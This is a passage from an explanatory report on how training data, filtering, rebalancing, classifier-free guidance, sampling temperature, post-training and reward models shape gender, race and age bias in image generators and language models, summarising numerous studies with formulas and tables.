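To compare the data with the models, Girrbach and colleagues used 2,261 words for occupations and social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the pictures whose captions contained it, kept those that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They then had two early versions of Stable Diffusion, 1.1 and 1.4, generate 100 pictures for each word, and kept only those that clearly showed one man or one woman.

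Across the words, women's share in the training data had a correlation of 0.80 with their share in the generated pictures. Squaring the correlation gives 0.64, the R² of a straight line drawn through the points:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the line) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

R² is 1 if every point lies exactly on the line, and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average over all words. For CLIP, Girrbach and colleagues measured how much closer each word was to pictures of women than to pictures of men. R² was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71, depending on the test pictures. They summarise these results as a straight line predicting 60–70% of the gender bias in the models.

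The 60–70% figure refers to variation between words. It doesn't mean that the data caused that share of the stereotyped pictures, or that the models copied the data faithfully. R² can be high even if a model amplifies the imbalances in its training data. If a model moved every word's gender mix 50% further from an even split, the points would still lie on a straight line and R² would be 1. Predictions for individual words can also be far off. With an R² of 0.64, the typical error is 60% of the original spread, so if women's share varied between words by about 30 points, the line would typically be off by about 18.

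Several things could account for the remaining variation. A model can link a word to a gender indirectly, for instance if "engineer" often appears near "machine" and "machine" often appears with men. Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised R² by only one to three points, so a simple nonlinear relationship isn't the main reason. The two versions of Stable Diffusion also learned from parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection that Girrbach and colleagues didn't label but expected to resemble LAION-400M.

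The same comparison for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white. It is plausible that Stable Diffusion XL learned from its training pictures to show geologists as mostly white, but these results can't confirm it.

### Why a model can seem to exaggerate its data

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied a puzzle that R² can't address. Women were 25% of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's training pictures but only 10% of the engineers it generated, although training should make a model fit its data. The study covered 62 occupations, with 500 training pictures for each and 500 generated pictures for each of four prompts. Its formula for amplification uses the training pictures as the baseline:

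amplification = |women's share in the output − 50| − |women's share in training − 50|

For engineers, this is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The prompts, however, differed from the training captions. "A photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't mention gender, while nearly 60% of the captions did, through a word such as "female" or a first name. Among engineers whose captions gave a gender, 40% were women. Among those whose captions didn't, only 10% were, the same share as in the generated pictures. The percentages imply that about half of the engineer captions mentioned gender, which gives this breakdown for 100 training pictures:

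| Captions of engineer pictures | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention gender | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Don't mention gender | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| All captions | 25 | 75 | 25% |

Most of the training images of women engineers had captions that indicated gender, such as "female engineer" or a woman's name, so the model learned to associate women with those captions. The word "engineer" on its own appeared almost entirely with images of men. When the generated images are compared only with training images whose captions don't mention gender, the model's amplification of the gender imbalance among engineers falls from 15 points to zero.

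Seshadri and colleagues made the captions resemble the prompts in two ways. They removed captions that mentioned gender, and they used software to find the captions whose wording was closest to each prompt. Average amplification for Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell each time:

| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the job | 12.57 points |
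| Captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompt that don't mention gender | 4.35 points |

Similar wording matters partly because a job title can have several meanings. Captions with the word "president" also described the heads of companies and local associations, while the model mostly drew leaders of countries. Comparing the two groups is therefore a poor way to tell whether the model exaggerates patterns in its training data.

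In a final test, the model generated pictures from the training captions themselves, and amplification averaged 0.68 points. That figure is low partly because many of the captions specified a gender, which the model followed 98% of the time. For captions that didn't mention gender, amplification averaged 2.05 points, which is still small.

The remaining amplification averaged 4.35 points but varied a lot between prompts. It was only 1.11 points for prompts beginning "a photo of the face of" and 8.72 for those beginning "a portrait photo of", each followed by an occupation. For two of the four prompts, the average was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Caption wording therefore explains much, but not all, of the apparent amplification. Some of the rest could come from the CLIP text encoder, whose own training data OpenAI hasn't released, or from guidance, which can add skew when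 the model generates a picture.

Someone who asks for an engineer still gets women 10% of the time, although women make up 25% of the engineers in the dataset. The study offers a different explanation for this gap, which is that the model mostly learned what a job title ordinarily means when it is used without a qualifier.

### What captions leave unsaid

People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Linguists call this marking. The unusual case gets an extra word, and the plain term comes to mean the usual one. Among the training pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women mentioned gender, compared with 30% of those for men. Across the 62 occupations, Seshadri and colleagues also found that captions tended to use female terms less often in jobs where more of the pictures showed women, a moderate correlation of −0.46. Not all marking is deliberate, since the software also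 counted first names, and a caption such as "Maria Lopez, mechanic" may simply identify someone.

The effect of marking follows from the share of captions that leave gender out:

women's share among unmarked captions = w × u / (w × u + m × v)

Here w and m are the shares of women and men in all the pictures, u is the proportion of women's captions that don't mention gender, and v is the same proportion for men. For mechanics, u is 0.32 and v is 0.70. If 20% of the pictured mechanics were women (an invented figure), women would be only about 10% of the mechanics whose captions don't mention gender. Even if half of the pictured mechanics were women, that share would be about 31%. Adding pictures of women may therefore affect the results of occupation prompts less than hoped if people keep writing captions the same way.

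Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people use. This could help if the new captions mentioned gender equally often for women and men, but machine-written captions can introduce bias of their own. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, a 2024 study, compared short human captions with longer ones from three automatic methods. The longer captions mentioned more of the objects in a picture, but they also tended to have more gender bias and more invented details. Models trained on the most detailed captions showed the same problems.

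### Younger women and older men

Training data also affect how models portray women and men. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women looked younger than men on every platform. The gap also appeared in real ages, which don't depend on viewers' guesses. In pictures of celebrities whose real ages were available, women were 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia.

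Guilbeault and colleagues found no systematic age difference between working women and men in US census data, although they compared ages by industry because the census doesn't publish age and gender together for each occupation. In sales, production and service work, women were older than men in the census but younger in Google Images.

The age gap was wider for jobs with higher status and pay, but the correlations were weak, at about 0.1, so status or pay explained only about 1% of the variation between jobs.

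Language models contained the same association. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, social roles more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with age, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 roles. Eight other language models showed similar patterns.

In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, then used in ChatGPT, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations in science, technology and the arts. They used 16 female and 16 male names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. Applicants with women's names were on average 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 fewer years of experience. When the model chose the applicant's gender itself, the men were 1.3 years older than the women.

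The model then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men slightly more than women, although young women scored higher than young men. The differences were at most a few points, but they could still change the shortlist of an employer who interviews only the highest-ranked applicants.

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o mini's training data, so the study can't trace these résumés to particular web pages. The web is a likely source, though, because the pictures, the earlier models and the résumés show similar patterns. If so, a model could be accurate about one group and wrong about another. Actresses on IMDb are younger than actors, but a model that learns to associate women with youth from that data may apply the same association to chemists.

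The pictures also affect what people believe. Guilbeault and colleagues had 459 US participants use Google, some to find pictures of occupations and others to find unrelated pictures. Participants who chose a picture of a woman for an occupation estimated workers' ages 5.5 years lower than participants who chose a picture of a man. Part of that gap reflects beliefs they already had, but after allowing for those, looking at the pictures widened the gap by about 0.8 years.

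### Why word counts explain less about text

Language models learn stereotyped associations early in training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved copies of models from different points in training. They gave each copy pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not, and recorded which sentence it assigned a higher probability. In the smallest version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in the first 7% of the initial large-scale training phase, while the model was still learning basic language skills, and changed little afterwards.

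To see whether the preference came from the text, Yahia and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance:

PMI = log(P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)))

A positive pointwise mutual information (PMI) means that words occur together more often than expected by chance. The models tended to prefer a stereotyped sentence more strongly when its words had a higher PMI in the training text than the words of the alternative sentence. This relationship was absent before training and appeared within the first few thousand steps. The sentences covered many kinds of stereotypes, so the result supports the general idea that models learn stereotypes from word co-occurrence more than it supports any claim about engineers.

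Counting pronouns near job titles in the training data can predict the gender of a model's characters very poorly. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied OLMo 3, a later model whose developer published the training data and a copy of the model from each stage of training. They prompted it to write stories about people in 15 occupations, without specifying gender. Even before post-training, women made up a larger share of the model's characters than of US workers in the same occupations, except in the jobs most dominated by men.

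Developers then trained the model on about 2.1 million example requests and answers. The examples linked most of the 15 occupations mainly to men, yet training on them multiplied the odds of a female character by 2.3, enough to raise the share of women from 40% to about 61%. Female words such as "she" and "woman" outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too little to explain the change.

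Part of the change may come from the test itself, because the original model continued the opening of a story, while the later versions received an instruction. A simple count also gives the same weight to a real person in a news summary and an invented character in a story. If the examples included a few thousand stories with women as main characters, those stories might influence new ones more than a much larger number of passing mentions. Gadhia and colleagues didn't test this.

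This result is compatible with the finding that stereotypes hardly change after early training. Post-training increased the share of characters who were women across occupations, but the same jobs remained the most strongly associated with men. Counts from the training data may predict how jobs rank by their share of women better than they predict the overall share.

### Whether larger datasets help

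If a training dataset grows but its ratio of women to men engineers stays the same, a model has more examples of the same imbalance. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, a 2025 study of about 2.3 million generated pictures, found that larger image models weren't noticeably less biased than smaller ones.

Al Sahili and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size more directly by comparing CLIP-style models of the same design trained on either 400 million or 2 billion LAION image-text pairs. They measured how unevenly the models matched faces of women and men with words about crime and character. They concluded that more data increased bias, but average gender skew rose in only two of the four comparisons and fell in the other two, once by a large amount. The safer conclusion is that size alone has no reliable effect. The source of the data mattered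 more, though no source was best on every measure.

Training on captions in more languages doesn't necessarily reduce stereotypes. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, a 2025 audit of multilingual CLIP models, found stronger gender stereotypes than in English-only versions, even for English words. Every kind of stereotype in the audit increased with Spanish and French, which mark gender grammatically.

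### What filtering removes

Developers filter the data they collect. To build LAION-400M, they used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its caption and discarded pairs below a threshold. This removes broken captions and advertising text, but it also makes the training data of later models depend on CLIP's associations.

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examined the same kind of filter on CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs. The filter keeps about 30% of them. It discarded data about LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and kept more material from Western countries than from elsewhere. Some of these groups were already rare before filtering.

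Filtering out older women and younger men would leave a dataset in which women are younger and men are older. Guilbeault and colleagues found the same distortion online, so filtering may widen the age gap that models learn. The two studies used different data, and neither tested this directly.

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. The choice of dataset predicted bias better than the size or design of the model, and datasets filtered to improve performance tended to produce more biased models. But the tests measured whether a model associated groups with pleasant or unpleasant things, and some compared flowers with insects. A better model may also learn harmless associations like these more strongly. The study gives good reason to examine filters,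 but it provides little evidence about how a filter changes pictures of engineers.

Other filters have mixed effects. *FairDeDup*, a 2024 study, found that removing near-duplicate pictures from LAION-400M strengthened some biases and weakened others. A modified method that took fairness into account did better in nearly all the cases tested.

Yahia and colleagues compared language models trained on 25 mixtures of text. Removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on both tests but moved race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the stereotype score on one test by 3.7 points for one collection of text and lowered it by 1.9 for another. The 1.9-point drop may be noise, because scores on that test had a standard deviation of 1.2 points among models trained on identical data from different random starting points.

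### What rebalancing can and can't change

Developers can choose training data so that each job appears equally often with women and men. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *CLIP the Bias* by training more than 150 CLIP models, most of them on a billion image-text pairs each. Because they changed the data and retrained the models, their results are stronger evidence of causation than a correlation between existing datasets and models would be.

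They measured two biases that closely match the distinction between representation and stereotype. Representation bias was a general lean towards "man" or "woman" for pictures that gave no reason to choose either. Association bias was a difference in how strongly the model linked occupations to pictures of men and women. Balancing the data reduced both, but they responded differently:

- Representation bias depended mainly on the data the model saw last. Balanced data in only the final 10% of training had a large effect.
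- Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came early or late.

A short correction at the end of training can change the gender a model uses by default while leaving much of the link between gender and jobs in place.

Balancing from the beginning didn't remove that link either. In a test with a newer design, the model saw a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and chose which showed a person with a given job. The researchers recorded the gap between how often it chose the man and the woman, and reported the largest gap for any job:

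| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

The largest gap fell by only 12% to 28%, possibly because other objects preserve the association. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example of pilots. Even if the data contain equal numbers of women and men as pilots, a cockpit looks like a machine, and other pictures may link machines with men. They tried to break these indirect links by also balancing gender against objects such as computers and briefcases. Compared with simpler balancing, this reduced representation bias further but made association bias worse, probably because the method couldn't meet so many conditions at once.

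Rebalancing training data doesn't necessarily make a model less capable. With lightly filtered data, it made models better at classifying pictures but less accurate at matching pictures to captions in searches. With better-filtered data and the newer design, it slightly improved both. The study tested only models that match pictures to captions, not whether an image generator trained on balanced data would draw more women as engineers.

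Developers can generate pictures where real ones are scarce, but a model trained on them may still be biased. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, a 2024 study of synthetic pictures, found that bias persisted when researchers added altered pictures to balance the groups. Image generators leave small traces in their pictures, and the trained model used those traces as clues to gender and tended to label altered pictures as women. Using synthetic pictures for every group avoided the problem because the traces no longer distinguished women from men.

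## How generation favours the most typical person

A model may learn from its data that 60% of engineers are men and 40% are women, and still show a man nearly every time. The settings and training used to give users sharp pictures and fluent text that fit their requests tend to make likely results even more likely.

The effect often resembles raising each probability to a power and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Squaring 60% and 40% gives 0.36 and 0.16, so women's share falls to 0.16 out of 0.52, or 31%. Higher powers shrink the smaller group quickly unless the split was nearly even to begin with:

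| Women's share before | Power 2 | Power 5 | Power 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 46% | 40% | 35% |
| 40% | 31% | 12% | 5% |
| 20% | 6% | 0.1% | 0.003% |

### Guidance in image models

At each step of making a picture, a diffusion model normally estimates the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt. The software then combines the two estimates:

guided estimate = estimate without the prompt + w × (estimate with the prompt − estimate without the prompt)

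The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 1, the empty-prompt estimates cancel out and the model follows the prompt as it learned it. A larger w exaggerates the difference the prompt makes, which gives clearer pictures that fit the request better but vary less. The default is 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 7 in Stable Diffusion 3. Some papers write the formula so that 0 means no guidance, so their values are one lower.

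In an idealised case, guidance changes the probability of a picture x to something proportional to:

p(x) × p(prompt | x)^w

Here p(x) is the probability of the picture with no prompt, and p(prompt | x) is how well the prompt fits it. Suppose a model shows equal numbers of women and men without a prompt, and "engineer" lowers women's share to 40%. By Bayes' rule, the fit for each group is proportional to its share after the prompt divided by its share before. This ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women and 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for men. At w = 2, the ratios are squared, so women's share is 0.64/(0.64 + 1.44), or about 31%. At w = 7.5, it is about 5%.

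The mix without a prompt matters too. In logits, or log odds, the idealised result is:

logit(output) = w × logit(share with the prompt) − (w − 1) × logit(share without the prompt)

The guidance scale therefore acts as a slope, which exaggerates differences between jobs. The empty prompt adds a shift, which is zero only if that prompt produces an even split. Guidance pushes a group's share away from its share under the empty prompt. For example, if the empty prompt produces 60% women, a job that the model has learned as exactly half women falls to 40% women at w = 2 and 23% at w = 4.

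Real sampling only approximates the formula, which describes a target at each level of noise. The guided estimates that the software follows between levels don't lead exactly from one target to the next. The share of women in finished pictures can therefore differ from the formula's prediction and has to be measured.

### What happens to 33 jobs

In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the share of women in generated pictures of 33 jobs, including engineer, programmer and scientist, at five guidance scales. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and a version of Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2, and generated 300 pictures per job at each scale.

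In FLUX.2, the gap between a job's highest and lowest share of women across the five guidance scales averaged 15.9 percentage points. At each job's most skewed setting, an average of 94% of the people had the same gender. In a test of Stable Diffusion 3 with four wordings per job, the average gap was 9.9 points. These gaps are smaller than in the toy case, partly because many jobs are already so one-sided at low guidance that their share of women can't change much.

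Kim and colleagues used CLIP to label gender and dropped pictures when its confidence was below 70%. If stronger guidance makes people look more conventionally male or female, they would have dropped fewer pictures at high guidance scales, which could explain a little of the change.

A simpler experiment supports guidance as the cause. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on coloured digits, with digits standing in for jobs and red or green for gender. Red made up from 20% to 80% of a digit's pictures. Without guidance, the colour shares in the model's output were within 2 percentage points of those in the training data. The gap grew with the guidance scale, and about two thirds of the change came between the two lowest scales. When the researchers guided one model with separate classifiers trained on opposite colour patterns, the shares moved in opposite directions. The direction of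 the skew therefore depends on the guidance signal as well as on which colour is the majority in the model.

### Why men's majorities grow more

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* found that image models almost always exaggerated the majority in jobs that men dominate in the US. In jobs that women dominate, Flux models exaggerated the majority more often than they reduced it, while Stable Diffusion models did the reverse. To see how much guidance contributes to this asymmetry, Kim and colleagues compared low and high scales for 25 jobs with US employment figures, using four wordings for each:

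| Effect of raising the guidance scale | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Male-majority cases in which men's share rose | 75% | 96% |
| Female-majority cases in which women's share rose | 71% | 40% |
| Average rise in men's share in those cases | 8.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Average rise in women's share in those cases | 5.2 points | 13.1 points |

With only about 50 cases in each group, the difference between 75% and 71% could easily be due to chance, but the difference in FLUX.2 is far too large for that.

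The empty prompt explains the asymmetry between men's and women's gains. As guidance increased, jobs with about 61% women in Stable Diffusion 3, or 63% in FLUX.2, kept roughly the same share. Jobs below that balance point lost women and jobs above it gained them. In the idealised formula, the balance point equals the share of women generated without a prompt, so both models seem to lean towards women by default. When Kim and colleagues tested this by shifting the empty prompt towards "male", the balance point fell to 52% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 50% in FLUX.2, and the asymmetry shrank.

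The cause of the lean is less certain. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers may have rebalanced gender during training, but neither model's training data is public. If they are right, adding women to a model's general output could leave fewer women among the engineers it depicts at the guidance scales people use. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION data with more men than women, had its balance point on the male side, though its results were noisier.

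The same mechanism might help explain why Midjourney showed mostly women for "a person" but mostly men for "a scientist". But Kim and colleagues didn't test Midjourney, and "a person" isn't an empty prompt.

The wording of the prompt can determine whether stronger guidance raises or lowers the share of women shown in a job. At low guidance, the four neutral wordings sometimes gave very different shares of women for the same job. If one wording puts the share above the balance point and another puts it below, stronger guidance widens the gap between them.

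### Race does not always follow the majority

Kim and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3 for race using four labels: white, Black, Asian and Indian. The racial mix changed by an average of 20.2 points between the two most different scales, so about a fifth of the people would have to change group to turn one mix into the other. The largest group gained share from a smaller group in images of authors but lost share to a smaller group in images of scientists.

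The scientist result is consistent with guidance, which can reduce a majority's share as well as increase it. Suppose a model generates 70% white people without a prompt and 60% for "scientist" (invented figures). White people are still the majority, but the prompt has lowered their share, so guidance lowers it further. At w = 4, the idealised formula reduces it to about 28%. "Typical" here means whatever distinguishes scientists from people in general, which may not be what most scientists in the training data look like.

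### Kim and colleagues' correction

Kim and colleagues divide a model's total bias into model bias, the distance from a chosen target at a reference scale, and guidance bias, the change from there to the user's scale. Their theory gives a condition under which guidance adds no bias of its own:

women-to-men ratio at scale w = ratio at w = 0 × (average of f^w for women / average of f^w for men)

The guidance signal f measures how well a picture fits the prompt. If f has the same distribution among pictures of women and pictures of men, the averages of f^w for the two groups cancel, so women's share stays the same at every scale w. Equal averages of f alone don't guarantee this. If pictures of men all score 1 and pictures of women score 0.5 or 1.5 equally often, both groups average 1, but the average of the squares is 1 for men and 1.25 for women, so women's share would grow at w = 2.

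This result applies to the target distribution defined by the formula. Kim and colleagues extend it to the actual distribution of finished pictures only for a simplified case, with bell-shaped data and a simple form of f. For real networks, the condition can guide design but does not guarantee that the result will hold.

The StayFair method adjusts the empty prompt instead of the user's. It moves the numbers that represent the empty prompt along the line between "male" and "female", by the amount that keeps women's share as similar as possible at low and high guidance. In FLUX.2, this cut the average change in share between low and high guidance from 15.9 points to 8.4, and the majority gender's average share at the most skewed setting from 94% to 86%, with almost no change in picture quality. For race in Stable Diffusion 3, it cut the change from 20.2 points to 16.0.

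StayFair keeps a model's mix steadier but doesn't make it even, so a model that starts with few women engineers will still produce few. It works best alongside a method that changes the starting mix. Other researchers had retrained a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for gender balance at a scale of 7.5. Its mix still moved by 19.3 points across scales, and StayFair reduced this to 9.4. StayFair's search also needs many test pictures for each prompt. A quicker version with ten test pictures cut Stable Diffusion 3's movement on new prompts only from 9.9 points to 8.6, while the full search cut it to 7.8, and a bad estimate can make the skew worse.

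### The number of steps

The number of noise-removal steps matters as well as guidance. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied only this number, from 6 to 250. Men's share tended to rise with more steps, ranging from 94.9% to 98.7%. Women made up between about one in 20 and one in 77 of the lawyers.

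Picture quality, as scored by software, soon stopped improving while men's share kept rising. Roos and colleagues suspect that large steps introduce small errors that sometimes change a picture that would usually have shown a man, and that later steps repair the picture without undoing the change, but they haven't confirmed this. The result complicates audits, because the share of women a trained model produces depends on the settings used to run it.

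### Why some variety survives

In the idealised formula, a minority's share can fall as close to zero as the user likes, but real pictures seem to keep more variety. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical reason. "Mode collapse" means that a model returns only one or a few of the kinds of output it could produce.

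They treat the possible pictures for a prompt as several clusters, all equally far from the average picture without a prompt. They treat the pictures without a prompt as a single broad cloud, because models produce cruder pictures when they have no prompt to follow. For this simplified world, they prove exactly what guidance does. It magnifies the features that distinguish each cluster, and it pulls pictures towards the one the model would make if its starting noise were zero everywhere. The strength of the pull is:

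weight = constant × exp(−((w − 1) / 2w) × d²)

Here d measures how far a picture's starting noise would be from zero. The factor (w − 1)/2w is 0 without guidance, 0.25 at w = 2 and 0.43 at w = 7.5, and never reaches 0.5. Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that the pull never becomes narrower than the natural spread of a single cluster, however strong the guidance is. This limits how tightly pictures can bunch together, but it doesn't guarantee a small cluster far from the centre any particular share of them.

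To test the direction of the pull, researchers looked for prompts that FLUX.2 split almost evenly between two results without guidance, such as an animal facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. They made 512 pictures per prompt at each guidance scale up to 12, and approximated the zero-noise picture by removing the coarse patterns from the starting noise. The share of pictures that matched it grew with guidance, but some pictures still showed the alternative at the highest scale. The main results show only the five prompts with the largest increases, so they show the effect at its strongest.

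None of these prompts asked for a person at work, so extending the result to engineers is an inference. It would also require knowing who appears in the zero-noise picture of an engineer, and that person may not belong to the majority. Kim and colleagues' explanation depends on the gender mix without a prompt, while this one depends on a single central picture, so the two could lead to different predictions for the same job. For gender, the measurements on 33 jobs are the better guide.

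### Temperature and the first name

Language models have a setting that works much like guidance. Temperature, T, changes the probability p of each possible next token to something proportional to:

p^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the software samples from the model's unaltered probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales them, so a 60–40 split between "he" and "she" becomes 69–31. At 0.2 the split becomes 88–12, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token.

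An early name such as James determines the later pronouns, so the model does not choose the character's gender again in the hundreds of tokens that follow. Any sharpening of the probabilities at the name therefore affects the whole text.

But the most likely name can belong to the less likely gender. In an invented example, six men's names have a probability of 10% each, for a total of 60%, and two women's names have 20% each, for a total of 40%. Women would be 40% of the engineers at a temperature of 1, 57% at 0.5 and 100% at zero. A model could therefore return women nearly every time even though it gives men's names more probability in total. Asking for the gender before the name could reverse the result.

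### How post-training reduces variety

Raising the temperature can't restore variety if training has already removed nearly all of it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts for which every option should have been equally likely, and models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the leading option's logit exceeded its rival's by more than 14, or odds of over a million to one. Doubling the temperature to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

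Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss through different versions of OLMo 3. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from summaries to stories, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning:

| Version of OLMo 3 | Variety kept, compared with the original model |
|---|---|
| Trained on examples, then preferences, then rewards, to answer directly | 34% |
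| Trained in the same order, to reason first | 38% |
| Trained on rewards alone | 93% |

The reasoning version lost 62% of its variety when it learned from example answers, nearly all of them written by two other models. The direct version learned from examples from more sources and lost less variety at that stage, but it lost another 23 points when it learned from preferences between pairs of answers. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss depends on the training data as well as the training method.

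On a creative-writing task, both versions lost about 63% of their variety, yet a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. The stories' vocabulary became more varied while their meanings converged. Stories that use different words can therefore still be about much the same person, though Karouzos and colleagues didn't record the characters' gender or race.

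### Do people prefer the typical answer?

Developers often train models on people's ratings, and raters seem to favour familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a model without post-training considered its wording more probable. Zhang and colleagues describe the rating as:

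rating = true quality + α × log(original probability) + noise

They estimated α at 0.57 with one original model and 0.65 with another, and both estimates were clearly above zero. Training to maximise ratings also includes a penalty, β, for moving too far from the original model. Solving for the best compromise gives:

new probability ∝ original probability^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

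When two answers are equally good, the quality terms cancel and only the effect of the power γ remains. If α equals β, γ is 2 and a 60–40 split becomes 69–31, as it does at a temperature of 0.5. A story about a woman engineer is presumably as good as one about a man, so a preference for typical text would decide which is favoured.

There is good evidence that raters have this preference, but how much it contributes to low variety is less certain. The pairs were matched for correctness but not clarity, so raters may have preferred probable wording partly because it was easier to read. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test for gender or race in occupations.

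Typicality also can't explain why post-training so often adds women. In OLMo 3's stories, women went from a minority of characters to a majority, but a preference for the original model's usual answer should generally have made men more common. Something else must have changed which answer was most likely, and typicality might then help explain why models give that answer nearly every time in generated profiles.

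Some of the lost variety can be recovered. When asked to name a US state, models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. When Zhang and colleagues asked for several answers with a probability for each, the probabilities came close to how often the states appear in a large body of web text. In creative writing, the same kind of request raised variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level. Karouzos and colleagues argue that changes made when a model is used can't repair the loss, but they tested only switching off the model's written reasoning. They didn't test asking it for a range of answers.

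### Image reward models

Image developers also use reward models, programs that score pictures in place of human judges or to check that a picture fits its prompt. A developer can train a generator to earn higher scores, or make several pictures and keep the one that scores best. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores depend on who is in the picture, and their evidence concerns occupations.

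Researchers gave reward models sets of similar faces that differed mainly in race and gender, along with prompts about jobs, traits and other descriptions. Of the 30 prompts with the largest gender differences in score, an average of 27 named a job. Men's faces tended to score higher for jobs held mostly by men in the US, and women's faces for jobs held mostly by women. Men's faces still scored higher for a substantial number of female-majority jobs, but the reverse didn't happen for male-majority jobs. The differences were smaller when the pictures included uniforms and workplaces, which suggests that reward models rely more on gender when an image has few other cues.

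Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested what happens when software changes a picture to raise its score from a reward model. They searched for starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt was only "a photo of a doctor", then adjusted the noise to raise the score. With a reward model called HPS, 89% of the people who weren't white at the start appeared white by the end. The figure was 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the women also appeared as men by the end.

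When the researchers adjusted the noise to lower the score instead, people who weren't white mostly stayed that way. This suggests that adjusting such unusual starting points doesn't by itself return the picture to the generator's default. The labels are weaker evidence, because CLIP assigned them and HPS is itself a modified version of CLIP. The study also used three generators that make a picture in one step, so it doesn't show how much reward models have shaped any particular commercial product.

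Human ratings are a plausible source of these preferences. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), a study of video generators, found gender and ethnic preferences in collections of human ratings and examined how those preferences carry over into reward models trained on the ratings. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that several reward models trained on human preferences gave higher scores to more attractive faces. The reward model ImageReward was less affected, perhaps because its raters were instructed to put less weight on personal taste.

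Reward models can change how people look as well as who appears. When Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised pictures for PickScore, a reward model trained on users' choices, the share that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 for pictures of men. The prompts described everyday scenes, such as a person holding a phone. A generator tuned this way might sexualise women engineers too, but this part of the study didn't test job prompts.

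## What developers' corrections change and what they leave

Developers can correct a model's demographic defaults by rewriting the user's prompt, training the model on preferred answers, retraining it to produce a chosen mix of people, or steering it while it generates a picture. Users can also ask for variety themselves. All of these methods can change how many women or people of colour appear, but most still leave women more common among nurses than among engineers. Changing the numbers also doesn't in itself change how the people look.

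### Rewriting the prompt

When someone asked ChatGPT for a picture in 2023, a language model wrote a longer prompt and sent it to the image generator. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how the company used this step to vary the people in the images. If a request did not specify a person's gender or race, GPT-4 could add them, so "a portrait of a veterinarian" became several prompts describing different vets. This step did not change the image generator itself.

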